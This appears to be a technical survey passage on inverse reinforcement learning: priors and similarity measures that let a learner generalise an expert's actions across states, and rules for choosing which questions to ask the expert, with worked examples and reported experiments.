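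In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the reward as a computer program, within an evolutionary search for programs that fit the expert's recordings. They tested the method on simulated robots, instructions in a small grid world and tasks in Android apps. They report accurate rewards, and policies that perform well compared with those from imitation learning and from reinforcement learning with the true reward.

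A reward program written by a language model and selected by search is easier to check than a neural network because a person can read the code. But allowing any program does not restrict the reward, since a program can list the expert's recorded actions and reward only those. If such a method generalises, it must be because of the kinds of program that the language model tends to write and the search tends to keep. A designer should check the code for conditions that single out individual states, and remove them before trusting the reward anywhere else.

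## Linking states through a prior or a measure of similarity

A reward built from a few features lets a learner apply what it learns in some states to others because it excludes most policies, but it fails if the expert's policy is among those excluded. A designer can avoid that risk by keeping every policy as a candidate and giving some more weight. This is the main objection to the argument about rich reward classes, because a class that contains every policy rules out generalisation only for a learner that has to be certain or whose prior treats the states as independent.

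### What a class allows and what a prior favours

With two states, x and y, and two actions, left and right, there are four deterministic policies. A designer can weight them in different ways.

| Action in x, action in y | Equal weights | Weights that favour matching actions |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 25% | 40% |
| Left, right | 25% | 10% |
| Right, left | 25% | 10% |
| Right, right | 25% | 40% |

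If the expert never errs and goes left in x, only the first two policies remain. Under equal weights they are equally likely, so the probability of "left" in y stays at 50%. Under the other weights it rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. With these weights and an expert who is right only 90% of the time, it rises to 74%. The policy class is the same under both sets of weights, and a learner that has to be certain must still ask about y.

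With more states, the prior can greatly reduce the number of answers the learner needs. On the line of 21 states, suppose the designer thinks that any two neighbouring states have the same best action with probability 95%, independently of the other pairs. All 2,097,152 policies remain possible. If the learner asks about the third, seventh, eleventh, fifteenth and nineteenth states and copies the nearest answer everywhere else, it can expect to be right in 94.9% of the states, compared with 61.9% when all policies have equal weight. Asking about the first five states instead gives only 79%.

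These figures depend on how well the prior fits the expert. If the expert alternates between left and right along the line, the learner gets the same answer to all five questions and predicts that action everywhere. It is wrong in all ten even-numbered states, and about 99% confident in eight of them. The learner can still recover by asking more questions, because the prior gave the alternating policy a small but nonzero weight. After 21 reliable answers it has the right policy, whereas a learner that allowed only policies with one peak would have ruled out every candidate.

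If the expert makes mistakes, the learner takes longer to recover from a misleading prior. Suppose the learner knows that the states on either side of x both go left, and the prior odds that x goes right are then 1 to 361. Each answer of "right" from an expert who is correct 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9, so the learner needs three such answers before it considers the exception more likely than not.

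### No free lunch, and why neural networks generalise anyway

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems show that no optimisation method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. The proof that a uniform prior over policies leaves each action with probability 1/m in every unasked state is a similar result. It matters in practice only if the expert is about equally likely to follow any of the mⁿ policies. On a map of 100 cells, almost all of the 4¹⁰⁰ policies look random, with no relation between the moves in adjacent cells. A designer who expected an expert to behave this way would have little reason to infer a reward.

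Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people generally get around such theorems with a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to candidates with shorter descriptions. "Always right" has a much shorter description than a list of 21 unrelated moves, so a few answers of "right" are enough to make it the candidate with the most weight.

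What a class allows can differ greatly from what a learner favours, as neural networks show. A large network can learn to reproduce labels randomly assigned to its training images, so it can represent practically any labelling of them. Trained on the correct labels, the same network also classifies most new images correctly. Counting the labellings it can represent would not have predicted this success, which depends on which labellings the architecture and training procedure favour and whether the real one is among them.

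A reward network with enough parameters can fit any policy if its input identifies each state and action, but training may still favour rewards that change gradually with the input. A network that receives coordinates will then tend to give nearby cells similar rewards, while one that receives a description of the terrain will tend to give similar rewards to patches of mud, even distant ones. The designer hasn't specified these preferences explicitly, so has to discover them by experiment, for example by training the network on simulated experts and checking its predictions in states it hasn't seen.

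GRACE (Sapora et al., 2025) relies on the kind of code its language model tends to write, while *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies more on data. Its demonstrations under several sets of transitions can rule out rewards that fit one environment by accident, even if the prior favours them. Good performance in the environment where the expert was recorded would not show whether either kind of reward transfers to other environments.

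### Bayesian IRL and the Ising prior

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed putting an explicit prior on the reward and updating it with the expert's actions. They assumed the same noisy expert that Lopes and colleagues later used, with η again setting how reliably it picks the best action. For a recorded set of pairs (x₁, a₁), (x₂, a₂) and so on, the posterior is

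P(r | data) ∝ P(r) · Πᵢ [ exp(ηQ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(xᵢ, b)) ],

where Q is the optimal action-value function for r. Anyone implementing the method should keep the sum in the denominator. Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into a constant, although it depends on r. Without it, adding 1 to every reward would raise the posterior even though it changes nothing about the expert's behaviour.

The posterior usually has no simple form, so their program, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible rewards and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. A small step in the reward usually changes the best policy little, so PolicyWalk keeps track of the current best policy and updates it instead of planning from scratch. The learner then averages the sampled rewards and follows the best policy for that average. This minimises the expected shortfall because the value of any fixed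 policy is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, so its expected value depends only on their averages.

Most of the priors in the paper draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. A Laplace distribution suits problems where most rewards are close to zero, and a Beta distribution suits those where a few goal states have high rewards and the others have low ones. Under such a prior, the learner can't use one state's reward to infer the reward of a neighboring state.

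An *Ising prior*, which comes from the physics of magnets, links them. In the paper's notation, its probability for a reward R is proportional to

exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s) ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets the strength of the link and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative for the prior to favour equal neighbours. If every reward is 1 or −1, H = 0 and J = −0.69, a single pair of neighbours matches with probability 80%.

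Suppose the expert looks one step ahead, choosing between cells a and b in x, and between cells a′ and b′ in y. The only neighbouring pairs are a with a′ and b with b′. The expert clearly prefers a to b, so a has reward 1 and b has −1. Under the Ising prior, moving to a′ is then better than moving to b′ with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, worse with probability 4%, and equally good otherwise. The probability that moving to a′ is optimal therefore rises from 75% to 96%, whereas with independent rewards it would stay at 75%.

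If rewards can take any value, the formula no longer always favours neighbours with equal rewards. Neighbouring rewards of 1 and 0.5 have a product of 0.5, while two rewards of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, so the prior favours the first pair even though its rewards differ more. A designer who wants neighbouring states to have similar rewards can instead penalise the squared difference between those rewards, or use a Gaussian process, which specifies how strongly the rewards of any two states are correlated.

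Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids traps and guards. They described each state by the agent's position and by facts such as whether it holds a key, and expected states that differ in one such fact to have similar rewards. For instance, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent picks up the treasure. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than independent uniform and Gaussian priors. They had chosen the games because they expected this similarity, so the result supports linking states where there is good reason to expect similar rewards.

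Lopes and colleagues mentioned this prior in 2009 as one way to make active sampling worthwhile, but didn't test it. They wrote that with such a prior the policy in some states "restricts the possible policies on other states", though strictly it only makes some of those policies less likely.

### Links that come from the transitions

Even when all rewards are independent under the prior, the expert's actions in different states can be linked, because those states can lead to the same later states. Suppose that in both states x and y, action 1 leads to state u and action 2 leads to state v, and that the agent then stays in u or v forever. The designer draws every reward independently from a standard normal distribution, including a separate reward for each action in x and y. All four policies for x and y are possible.

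In x, the advantage of action 1 over action 2 is

r(x, 1) − r(x, 2) + γ[V(u) − V(v)], with V(u) = r(u)/(1 − γ) and V(v) = r(v)/(1 − γ).

The advantage in y has the same last term. Seeing an expert take action 1 in x therefore makes it more likely that u is better than v, and so that action 1 is also best in y. The correlation between the two advantages is ρ = γ²/(γ² + (1 − γ)²), and the best actions in x and y are the same with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

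| Discount factor γ | Probability that the best actions in x and y match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 2/3 | about 80% |
| 0.9 | about 95% |

An expert who cares only about the next reward gives the learner no information about y, while a patient one reveals almost everything about it. A prior over rewards that looks neutral can therefore favour matching actions as strongly as the 80% prior over policies did.

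On the 10 × 10 grid, moves from nearby cells often lead to the same cell, so an answer about one cell carried some information about others even under the independent prior that Lopes and colleagues used. This further weakens their explanation of the result on that grid.

The link can also mislead the learner. If an expert goes from x to u for a reason specific to x, such as a pleasant path, a learner with γ = 0.9 will probably attribute the choice to u itself and expect the same action in y. A designer with no opinion about whether the actions should match can put the prior directly on the policies, or check by simulation what the prior on rewards implies about the policies.

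### Favouring policies in which similar states get similar actions

Boularias, Krömer and Peters (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Markov Field Policies*, put the link on the actions. The designer supplies a graph that joins states where the best actions are probably similar. To teach a robot to grasp objects, for example, the states can be points on an object's surface, with each point joined to its nearest neighbours. Leaving out a term that compares the states the actions lead to, the probability of a policy is proportional to

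exp( value of the policy + λ · number of joined pairs with the same action ).

With two joined states, two actions and no difference in value, λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 gives the 80% prior. If the estimated rewards favour "right" in y by 1, the probability that the expert chooses "left" in y after choosing "left" in x falls from 80% to about 60%. The learner thus balances its reward estimate against the expert's actions in nearby states.

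It also learns λ from the demonstrations. Boularias and colleagues point out that if the similarity measure is inaccurate, λ will be small and the method becomes maximum entropy IRL, an earlier method that ignores similarity. This is a useful safeguard, but the learner can check the graph only where the demonstrations include the expert's actions in both joined states. If the graph is right in the demonstrated region and wrong elsewhere, λ will be too large for the undemonstrated states, where the learner relies on the graph most.

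With m actions and n states, computing the exact probabilities takes a number of steps proportional to mⁿn², because the formula adds up the weights of all policies. This is impossible for four actions and 100 states. The paper suggests splitting the state space into weakly connected parts and reusing results for policies that differ in one state.

Linking actions works best when the designer has poor features for the reward, because a few wrong measurements do less damage if the surrounding states move the prediction back towards the right action. *Structured Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias et al.) presents an early version of the approach, intended for misspecified or noisy features. It reports an advantage on grid navigation and on a simulated robot that had to grasp unfamiliar objects.

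But nearby states often need different actions. For example, the expert moves in opposite directions on either side of a goal. A prior on rewards allows this, since it can assign similar rewards to the states around the goal while the planner computes the directions. Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment showed the same contrast between restricting actions and restricting rewards.

### Measuring how similar two states are

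Distance on a map is a crude guide to whether two states call for the same action. Two adjacent cells can lie on opposite sides of a wall, and two cells far apart can offer identical choices. A *bisimulation metric* instead compares what the actions do. It defines the distance between x and y as

d(x, y) = max_a [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γD(x, y, a) ],

where D(x, y, a) is the average distance between the next states after taking action a in x and in y, with the possible next states paired so as to make this average as small as possible. If moves always succeed, it is just the distance between the two next states. Because d appears on both sides, a program starts with all distances at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error at least by the factor γ.

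Suppose the rewards in x and y differ by at most 0.1 for every action, and the next states are never more than 0.5 apart. With γ = 0.9, the distance d(x, y) is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An action's Q values in x and y can't differ by more than this distance. So if the Q value of the expert's action in x is more than 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 above that of every other action, the same action is also best in y. The distance is doubled because the Q value of the expert's action could be 0.55 lower in y than in x, while another action's could be 0.55 higher.

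But an IRL learner doesn't know the reward, and leaving the reward out of the formula would make every distance 0. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the designer can replace the difference in reward with the largest difference in any feature. The bound then holds for every reward in the class. On the terrain map, two cells are at distance 0 if every sequence of moves crosses the same terrain from both, and an answer about one cell then applies fully to the other.

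*Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics* (Melo and Lopes, 2010) uses a metric of this general kind to turn learning from demonstration into classification. The classifier predicts an action for a new state from the demonstrated states, and a kernel, a function that turns distances into weights, gives closer states more influence. Suppose the weight is e⁻ᵈ, and a new state is at distance 0.2 from one state where the expert went left and at distance 2 from two states where it went right. "Left" then gets a total weight of 0.82 and "right" 0.27, so the learner goes left although the expert went right more often.

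In their tests, the method generalised about as well as IRL-based methods and needed much less computation to run. It also generalised better than other supervised methods that ignored the structure of the MDP. These results suggest that much of the generalisation in IRL comes from knowing how the environment works, and that a learner can use this knowledge without estimating a reward. However, the method does not produce a reward to plan with if the environment changes.

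Computing the metric takes a lot of computation because each round has to compare every pair of states under every action, and 100 states form 4,950 pairs. For large problems, researchers have developed metrics that a program can approximate from samples. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that one such metric bounds the difference in value between states. It also shows that a finite list of numbers for each state can preserve the distances with little distortion, so they are practical to store.

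But a bound on the difference in value between two states isn't enough to predict actions. On the six-cell grid with the reward in C, cells B and F both have a value of 9, but the best move is east in B and north in F. A designer who wants to transfer actions should check that the metric compares states action by action, as the formula above does.

Even then, the formula compares "east" only with "east", so it assigns a large distance to two cells that are mirror images, although an expert who goes east in one will go west in the other. A *homomorphism* can capture this symmetry by matching the states and actions of one part of the environment with those of another, so that matched actions lead to matched states. Exact matches are rare in practice, so a soft homomorphism lets a state correspond to several others to different degrees.

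*Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2010) uses this to extend the expert's policy to regions the expert hadn't visited. The learner can follow the extended policy directly or use it to estimate the expert's feature expectations, which an IRL method like that of Abbeel and Ng then takes as input. The second use helps when recordings are short, because their totals for each feature can be far from the expert's true averages. Boularias and Chaib-Draa report good policies from a few demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples* (Boularias and Chaib-draa, 2013) describes a related method, based on graph matching, that did well on simulated robot navigation, again with few examples.

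States with matching transitions can have different rewards. The left and right halves of the six-cell grid are mirror images, with A matching C and east matching west. If the expert goes east in A, the learner will predict that it goes west in C. But the reward is in C, so the expert stays there by walking into a wall. As with features, the designer has to include whatever distinguishes C for the expert.

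### When the expert's rationality is also unknown

All these methods assume a known link from the reward to the expert's behaviour, usually that the expert is optimal apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if the learner has to infer this link as well as the reward. They call the link a *planner*, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. The learner knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

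Without further assumptions, any reward fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. One might hope that a simplicity prior would favour the right pair, as it favours "always right" on the line. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, and give three simple pairs that fit any policy:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
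- The reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any planner and reward that fit π can also produce π, by applying the planner to the reward. Each of the three pairs can be produced by adding a short program to the one for π. So none of their programs can be much longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits, provided the programming language can express the extra steps briefly. Measuring complexity by running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

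A sensible pair of planner and reward also has an opposite whose description is nearly the same length. If a walker on the grid heads for C, it may like C and plan well, or it may hate C and always choose the worst plan for its own goals. Both accounts predict the same moves, even after somebody builds a wall or moves the cells, so demonstrations in more environments can't separate them. But a robot that tried to satisfy the reward in the second account would keep the walker away from C.

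The paper has weaker grounds for claiming that the true pair is more complex than the three degenerate ones, and it presents this claim as a conjecture. A realistic account of human planning has to describe many biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Critics reply that this shows only that the true pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the true pair might still be the shortest way to produce it. They add that similar reasoning would discredit simplicity in physics, since a "law" that lists everything that happens also fits all observations.

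The comparison with physics is imperfect because a physicist who could predict every event, including the outcomes of experiments nobody has run, would have little left to explain, while a learner that can predict every action still has to decide which actions were mistakes. The critics have a better case on the opposite pair, which reverses both the planner and the reward. A common simplicity prior halves a candidate's weight for every extra bit of program, so if the reversal takes ten extra bits, the opposite pair gets about a thousandth of the true pair's weight. Such a prior could get the sign of the reward right, though the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. It would not help against the degenerate pairs if their programs are shorter than the true pair's.

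None of this prevents generalisation across states. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy everywhere, and all the pairs they compare predict the same actions. A simplicity prior may therefore correctly predict what an expert would do in states nobody has asked about, and still fail to reveal what the expert wants.

A learner can ignore the problem if it only copies the expert, but if it plans with the inferred reward, perhaps to outperform the expert, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are plausible. One such assumption is that the expert is optimal apart from random errors. This excludes the degenerate pairs by fixing the planner, but it leads the learner to misinterpret people who make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, if someone puts off a medical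 appointment every week, the learner will conclude that they don't want to go.

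## Choosing the questions and asking them

Once a restricted class or a prior links the states, some questions are worth more than others. To find a good one, the learner repeats five steps:

1. Draw a set of rewards from the posterior, so that probable rewards come up often.
2. Solve the MDP for each of these rewards to find the best actions in every state.
3. Score every state by how much the sampled rewards disagree about it.
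4. Ask the expert what it would do in the state with the best score.
5. Add the answer to the data and update the posterior.

Lopes and colleagues set out this loop in 2009, and later methods mostly change the score in step 3. If there are only a few candidates, the learner can skip the sampling and weight each one by its posterior probability.

### Two questions on the six-cell grid

The candidates here are the six rewards that each give 1 per step in a single cell of the small grid. Melo and Lopes score each state x with a weighted vote, W(x). For each action, they add up the probabilities of the candidates for which it is optimal in x and subtract the probabilities of the rest. W(x) is the highest total of any action, and it equals 1 if all candidates share an optimal action. The learner asks about the state where W(x) is lowest.

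At the start, each of the six candidates has probability 1/6. In A, going east is optimal for four of them, so W = 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. In B, no action is optimal for more than three, so W = 0.

| Weighted vote | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| After "east" in B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 |

The learner can start by asking about B or E. If it asks about B and an expert who is right 90% of the time answers "east", the rewards for C and F become the two most probable, as before. These two rewards have the same optimal action in every cell except C and F, so the next question should be about one of those cells. If the expert then answers "north" in C, the probability of the reward for C rises to 0.86.

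On large problems, the learner can first merge states that every candidate treats the same, which leaves fewer to score. In Melo and Lopes's method for problems with ties, the learner stops asking questions once W exceeds a threshold in every state. A threshold of 0.9 means that in each state at least 95% of the probability supports some action.

### Votes, spreads and one-step forecasts

Imitation query-by-committee (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2011) also treats the candidates as voters. It scores a question by the *entropy* of the votes, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of candidates that favour an action. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and is 0 if all the votes agree and 1 if they split evenly between two actions. The formula, as Melo and Lopes print it, counts each candidate equally. With a fixed list of candidates, the scores will never change unless the designer replaces the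 counts with posterior probabilities.

The two scores can lead to different questions. Suppose the votes for four actions split 50/50/0/0 in one state and 55/15/15/15 in another. The weighted vote is 0 in the first state and 0.1 in the second, while the entropy is 1 bit in the first and 1.7 bits in the second. A reliable answer in the first state always rules out half the candidates. In the second, it rules out 63% on average, but only 45% if the expert takes the action with the most votes. In tests by Melo and Lopes, the two rules usually performed about equally, though the committee's performance seemed to drop more as the number of actions grew.

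The 2009 rule of Lopes and colleagues uses action probabilities instead of votes. For each action in a state, the learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, counts how many sampled rewards give the action a probability in each bin, and takes the entropy of those counts. The state's score is the average entropy over its actions.

This can send the learner to a state where the best action is already certain, as an example in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows. In one state, the first action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second is worth 1, so the first is always better. In another state, two actions are each worth 3 with probability 90% and 2 otherwise, so either could be better. The first state scores 1.0 and the second 0.86.

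Those scores treat any two different probabilities as distinct, but the binned rule doesn't. At the example's η = 2, the expert takes the better action in the first state with probability 0.9997 or 0.99999. Ten equal bins would put both values in the top bin, so the state would score 0. The problem returns with a noisier expert. At η = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95, which fall in different bins, and the scores are again 1.0 and 0.86. Counting votes for the best action avoids the mistake at any η.

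Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) score a question by how much its answer should improve the learner's policy. For every state and every possible answer, the learner works out what policy it would then follow and how much better that policy would be. In the worst case, choosing each question requires solving nm extra planning problems for n states and m actions, or 84,375 for a problem with 16,875 states and five actions. Melo and Lopes dropped the method from their comparison after the smallest problems because of its computing time. The learner also looks only one question ahead, so if no single answer would change the policy but two together would, it gives the first of those two questions a value of zero.

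### Asking where a mistake would be expensive

A disagreement may not matter if the actions in question are almost equally good. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score each state by how much reward the learner might lose from there. For each sampled reward, the learner computes how much less its current best policy would earn from that state than the optimal policy would. The state's score is a high percentile of these losses, usually the 95th, called the *value at risk*.

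Suppose the learner has 100 sampled rewards. Starting from x, its policy loses 8 under ten of them and nothing under the rest. Starting from y, it loses 0.5 under half of them and nothing under the rest. The value at risk is 8 in x and 0.5 in y, so the learner asks about x, although the samples are more evenly split on y. But if the policy lost 1,000 under four of the 100 samples and nothing under the rest, the value at risk would be 0. If rare disasters matter, the designer has to choose a higher percentile and draw enough samples to estimate it.

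The learner can also use this score to decide when to stop, finishing once the highest value at risk falls below a tolerance, such as 5% of the best achievable return. Brown and colleagues tested the bound on simulated table-setting tasks, where a robot had to learn where to put a vase or a spoon. The learner compared 50 random arrangements and asked about the riskiest. Over 100 trials, its placements were more accurate than when it asked random questions, and the bound stayed above the actual worst error while tightening with each demonstration. This was a favourable case, because the simulated preferences came from the same family of rewards that the learner was using.

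Asking about the state with the most value at risk can lead to a less useful question, because the loss from a state includes later mistakes. In another example from the 2025 paper on PAC learning, both actions in a first state lead to a second state. The two actions have rewards of +2 and −2 in the first state and +10 and −10 in the second, and the learner doesn't know which action earns which reward. With γ = 0.9, the value at risk is 22 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the learner asks about the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, that answer reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas an answer about the second state would have reduced it to 1.

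### Measuring what an answer would teach

A more general approach is to compute the *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the entropy of whatever the learner wants to know. For a question about an action, this is

(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of each candidate's prediction).

The second term removes the uncertainty that comes from the expert's own randomness. If two equally likely candidates predict "left" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each candidate's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expert's answer should therefore provide 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information on average.

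Leaving out the second term can stop the learning. Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) choose where a demonstration should start by adding up the entropy of the predicted actions along the way. One of the test grids in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* has a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave. All five actions there are equivalent, so the expert picks at random. The entropy stays at its maximum of 2.3 bits however often the learner asks, but the expected information gain is zero. With the Kweon rule, the learner asked for demonstrations from the jail every time and never learned anything useful.

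The designer still has to decide what the information should be about. *Reward-EIG*, one of two rules in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measures information about the reward. It suits a researcher who wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. A learner that only has to act well would waste questions this way, for example by measuring exactly how bad lava is after learning to avoid it.

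Information about the policy's total loss is also the wrong target. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth +50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of the two is which. The first action has the highest expected value, and its loss relative to the best action is certain to be 50. A question would therefore give no information about the loss, even though the answer could raise the learner's reward by 50.

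*PAC-EIG*, the other rule, avoids this by looking at individual actions. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. In the version used in the proof, each action in each state belongs to one of three categories: best, worse than the best by at most (1 − γ)ε, or worse by more. The threshold is (1 − γ)ε because losing that much at every step adds up to ε. The learner asks the question it expects to give the most information about these categories.

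### A guarantee and its price

The guarantee for PAC-EIG has a simple structure. As long as no policy meets the PAC condition, there must be a state where the learner's action has a real chance of being much worse than another. A noisy expert would behave differently there depending on which action is better, so an answer yields at least a certain amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually run out. In this report's notation, the expected number of questions is at most

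8 ln(3) m⁴n² / [δ(1 − e^{−η(1−γ)ε})²].

According to the paper, this is the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert. For n = 100, m = 5, η = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 360 billion questions, but in an experiment with those settings, the learner met the condition within 50. The formula is useful mainly as proof that the method can't get stuck as the Kweon rule does. It is too loose to help a designer estimate how many questions the learner will need.

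The formula also covers an unrestricted class and grows with n², so it gives no reason to expect that a better score will remove the need to ask about every state. Because the condition refers to the posterior, it guarantees nothing if the prior excludes the expert's reward or the learner has the wrong η.

### Ten questions for 16,875 states

In 2013, Melo and Lopes reported results that seem to show active sampling working very well. Their learner had a list of 500 candidate rewards, and the simulated expert made a mistake 10% of the time. Averaged over 200 trials, the learner found the right candidate after about 10 questions on a driving task with 16,875 states and five actions, and after about 20 on a 30 × 30 maze with 900 states, where some rooms act as traps.

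The length of the candidate list explains these numbers better than the size of the problems does. Log₂ 500 is about 9, so nine perfect halvings are enough to single out one of 500 candidates. With a 10% error rate, an answer to an evenly split two-way question yields only 0.53 bits, so about 17 questions are needed. Questions that split the candidates more than two ways can lower that number. The calculation doesn't involve the number of states, and the learner did worse on random problems with 50 or 100 states than on these much larger ones. Melo and Lopes suggest that the structure of the large problems helped tell the candidates apart.

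The list always contained the true reward and 499 random rewards with a similar range and share of zeros. The learner also knew the expert's exact error rate. A real designer rarely has such a list. But a result like this is realistic if the maze designer knows only that the reward is 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, because a complete list then has 900 entries and halving it about ten times leaves one. If every policy is possible in the driving task, the learner needs 16,875 reliable answers.

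The maze probably took longer because its reward was zero almost everywhere. Melo and Lopes point out that many sparse candidate rewards may lead to the same behaviour in large parts of the maze, so that few questions can tell them apart.

### Tests of the newer rules

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to testing rich reward classes, because two of its three environments have a separate unknown reward in every cell. Each test used 16 random instances, with five actions, a 10% chance that a random action replaced the intended one, and γ = 0.9.

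The first environment was a 6 × 6 grid with the jail cell. The learner knew the rewards of the goal and of ordinary cells, and had to find the rewards of mud, water and lava. With either information rule, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 instances.

The second was a 10 × 10 grid with an independent random reward in each cell and only two possible starting cells. The learner asked about one cell at a time. With PAC-EIG its loss fell to zero within 50 questions, and the other rules did clearly worse. But an agent that always starts in one of two cells never needs to know what to do in most of the others. Much of the saving in questions may therefore come from skipping those cells, which is possible even if the answers don't generalise to other cells at all.

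The third was an 8 × 8 grid, also with independent rewards, where the agent could start anywhere. The two information rules roughly matched value at risk and did better than the other older rules. Those they beat included the 2009 rule of Lopes and colleagues, which had shown no apparent advantage on a similar kind of reward. This suggests that the choice of score may have contributed to the earlier result, though the grids also differed in other ways.

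Even on 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, nearly as many as there are cells, Brown and colleagues' rule reduced the loss faster than random questions or the 2009 rule did. In a test with barriers and sparse rewards, random sampling took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as their rule to bring the worst loss below 0.01. All these experiments used simulated experts who behaved as the learner's model assumed.

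### What takes the computing time

Sampling the rewards usually takes far longer than scoring the states. On a grid with 100 states, the full method of Lopes and colleagues had to solve an MDP for each of about 12,000 samples. The approximation they used in their grid experiments solved 70 MDPs. In the 2025 experiments, sampling took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per question on one processor thread, and scoring took negligible time. On the two random grids, the learner saved time by sampling Q tables and converting them into rewards, which requires a subtraction instead of solving a planning problem.

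A faster approximation may not be good enough for choosing questions. The paper also tries variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, but finds its uncertainty estimates too unreliable. A short list of candidates avoids this problem because the learner can solve every MDP before the first question and then only has to update the probabilities.

### Experts with several goals

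The loop can also use a richer model of the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) assumes that at each decision the expert pursues a *subgoal*, a single cell that has a positive reward while all others have none. There are only n such rewards, one per cell, so the learner can solve for all of them in advance.

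The earlier expert walked in a circle from A to B, E, D and back to A. The 0/−1 reward that explained this policy had to list the expert's action in every state, but two subgoals are enough: the expert heads for E from A, B, C and F, and for A from D and E.

The number of subgoals has no upper limit, and on a grid the cell next to the agent can always serve as one. The model can therefore explain almost any behaviour, and it generalises because its prior gives more probability to reusing the same subgoal. In the earlier model that Šošić and colleagues build on, the prior probability that a demonstration belongs to an existing subgoal is proportional to the number already assigned to it, and the probability of a new subgoal is proportional to a constant α. If five demonstrations belong to one subgoal and one to another, and α = 1, the next demonstration belongs to the first subgoal with probability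 5/7, to the second with probability 1/7, and to a new one with probability 1/7. Their own version also takes into account how close demonstrations are in space or time. It gives probabilities for the expert's actions in new states, which makes it suitable for active learning. A designer who uses these predictions to choose questions should still subtract the expert's own randomness, or the learner may keep returning to states like the jail.

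### Other things to ask

A driver may find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to answer "What would you do in x?" for hundreds of separate snapshots. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning*, the learner can choose where such a demonstration starts. It scores the demonstration as a whole, because adding up separate scores for the states along the way would count the same information more than once.

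*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared whole demonstrations with answers about single states on small grids, where demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps. One demonstration gave the learner more information than one answer, but less than a separate answer for each step would have, because the learner could choose the state for every answer. On the structured grid, a single answer was almost as informative as a whole demonstration, probably because nearly all the information was in a few states. The better format therefore depends on whether nine separate answers take the expert more effort than one continuous demonstration.

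The learner can also ask "is action a optimal in x?" Melo and Lopes note that this turns the problem into one with two labels, so Nowak's results for generalised binary search apply directly. If the expert is indifferent between several actions, the learner can find all of the best ones from m such answers, whereas it would have to repeat the usual question until each had come up.

Some people can say how good a situation is even if they can't demonstrate what to do in it. Melo and Lopes let the learner ask for the reward in a state x and treat the answer u as a noisy version of the true reward r(x). The probability of an answer should be proportional to exp(−(u − r(x))²/σ). Their printed formula omits the leading minus sign, which would make large errors more likely than small ones. The learner first finds the state with the lowest weighted vote and groups the candidates by their best action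 there. It then asks for the reward in the state that best separates the groups.

This worked poorly on a 19 × 10 grid with a single goal. The answer is 0 in almost every cell, and each 0 rules out only one of 190 possible goals, while an answer such as "north" could rule out about half. Choosing the cells still worked somewhat better than sampling them at random. Learning became very fast, even with random questions, when the expert reported a *shaped* reward. A shaped reward includes one of the trivial rewards described earlier, which gives a hint in every cell without changing the best actions. But an expert who can give such hints already knows roughly how valuable each cell is.

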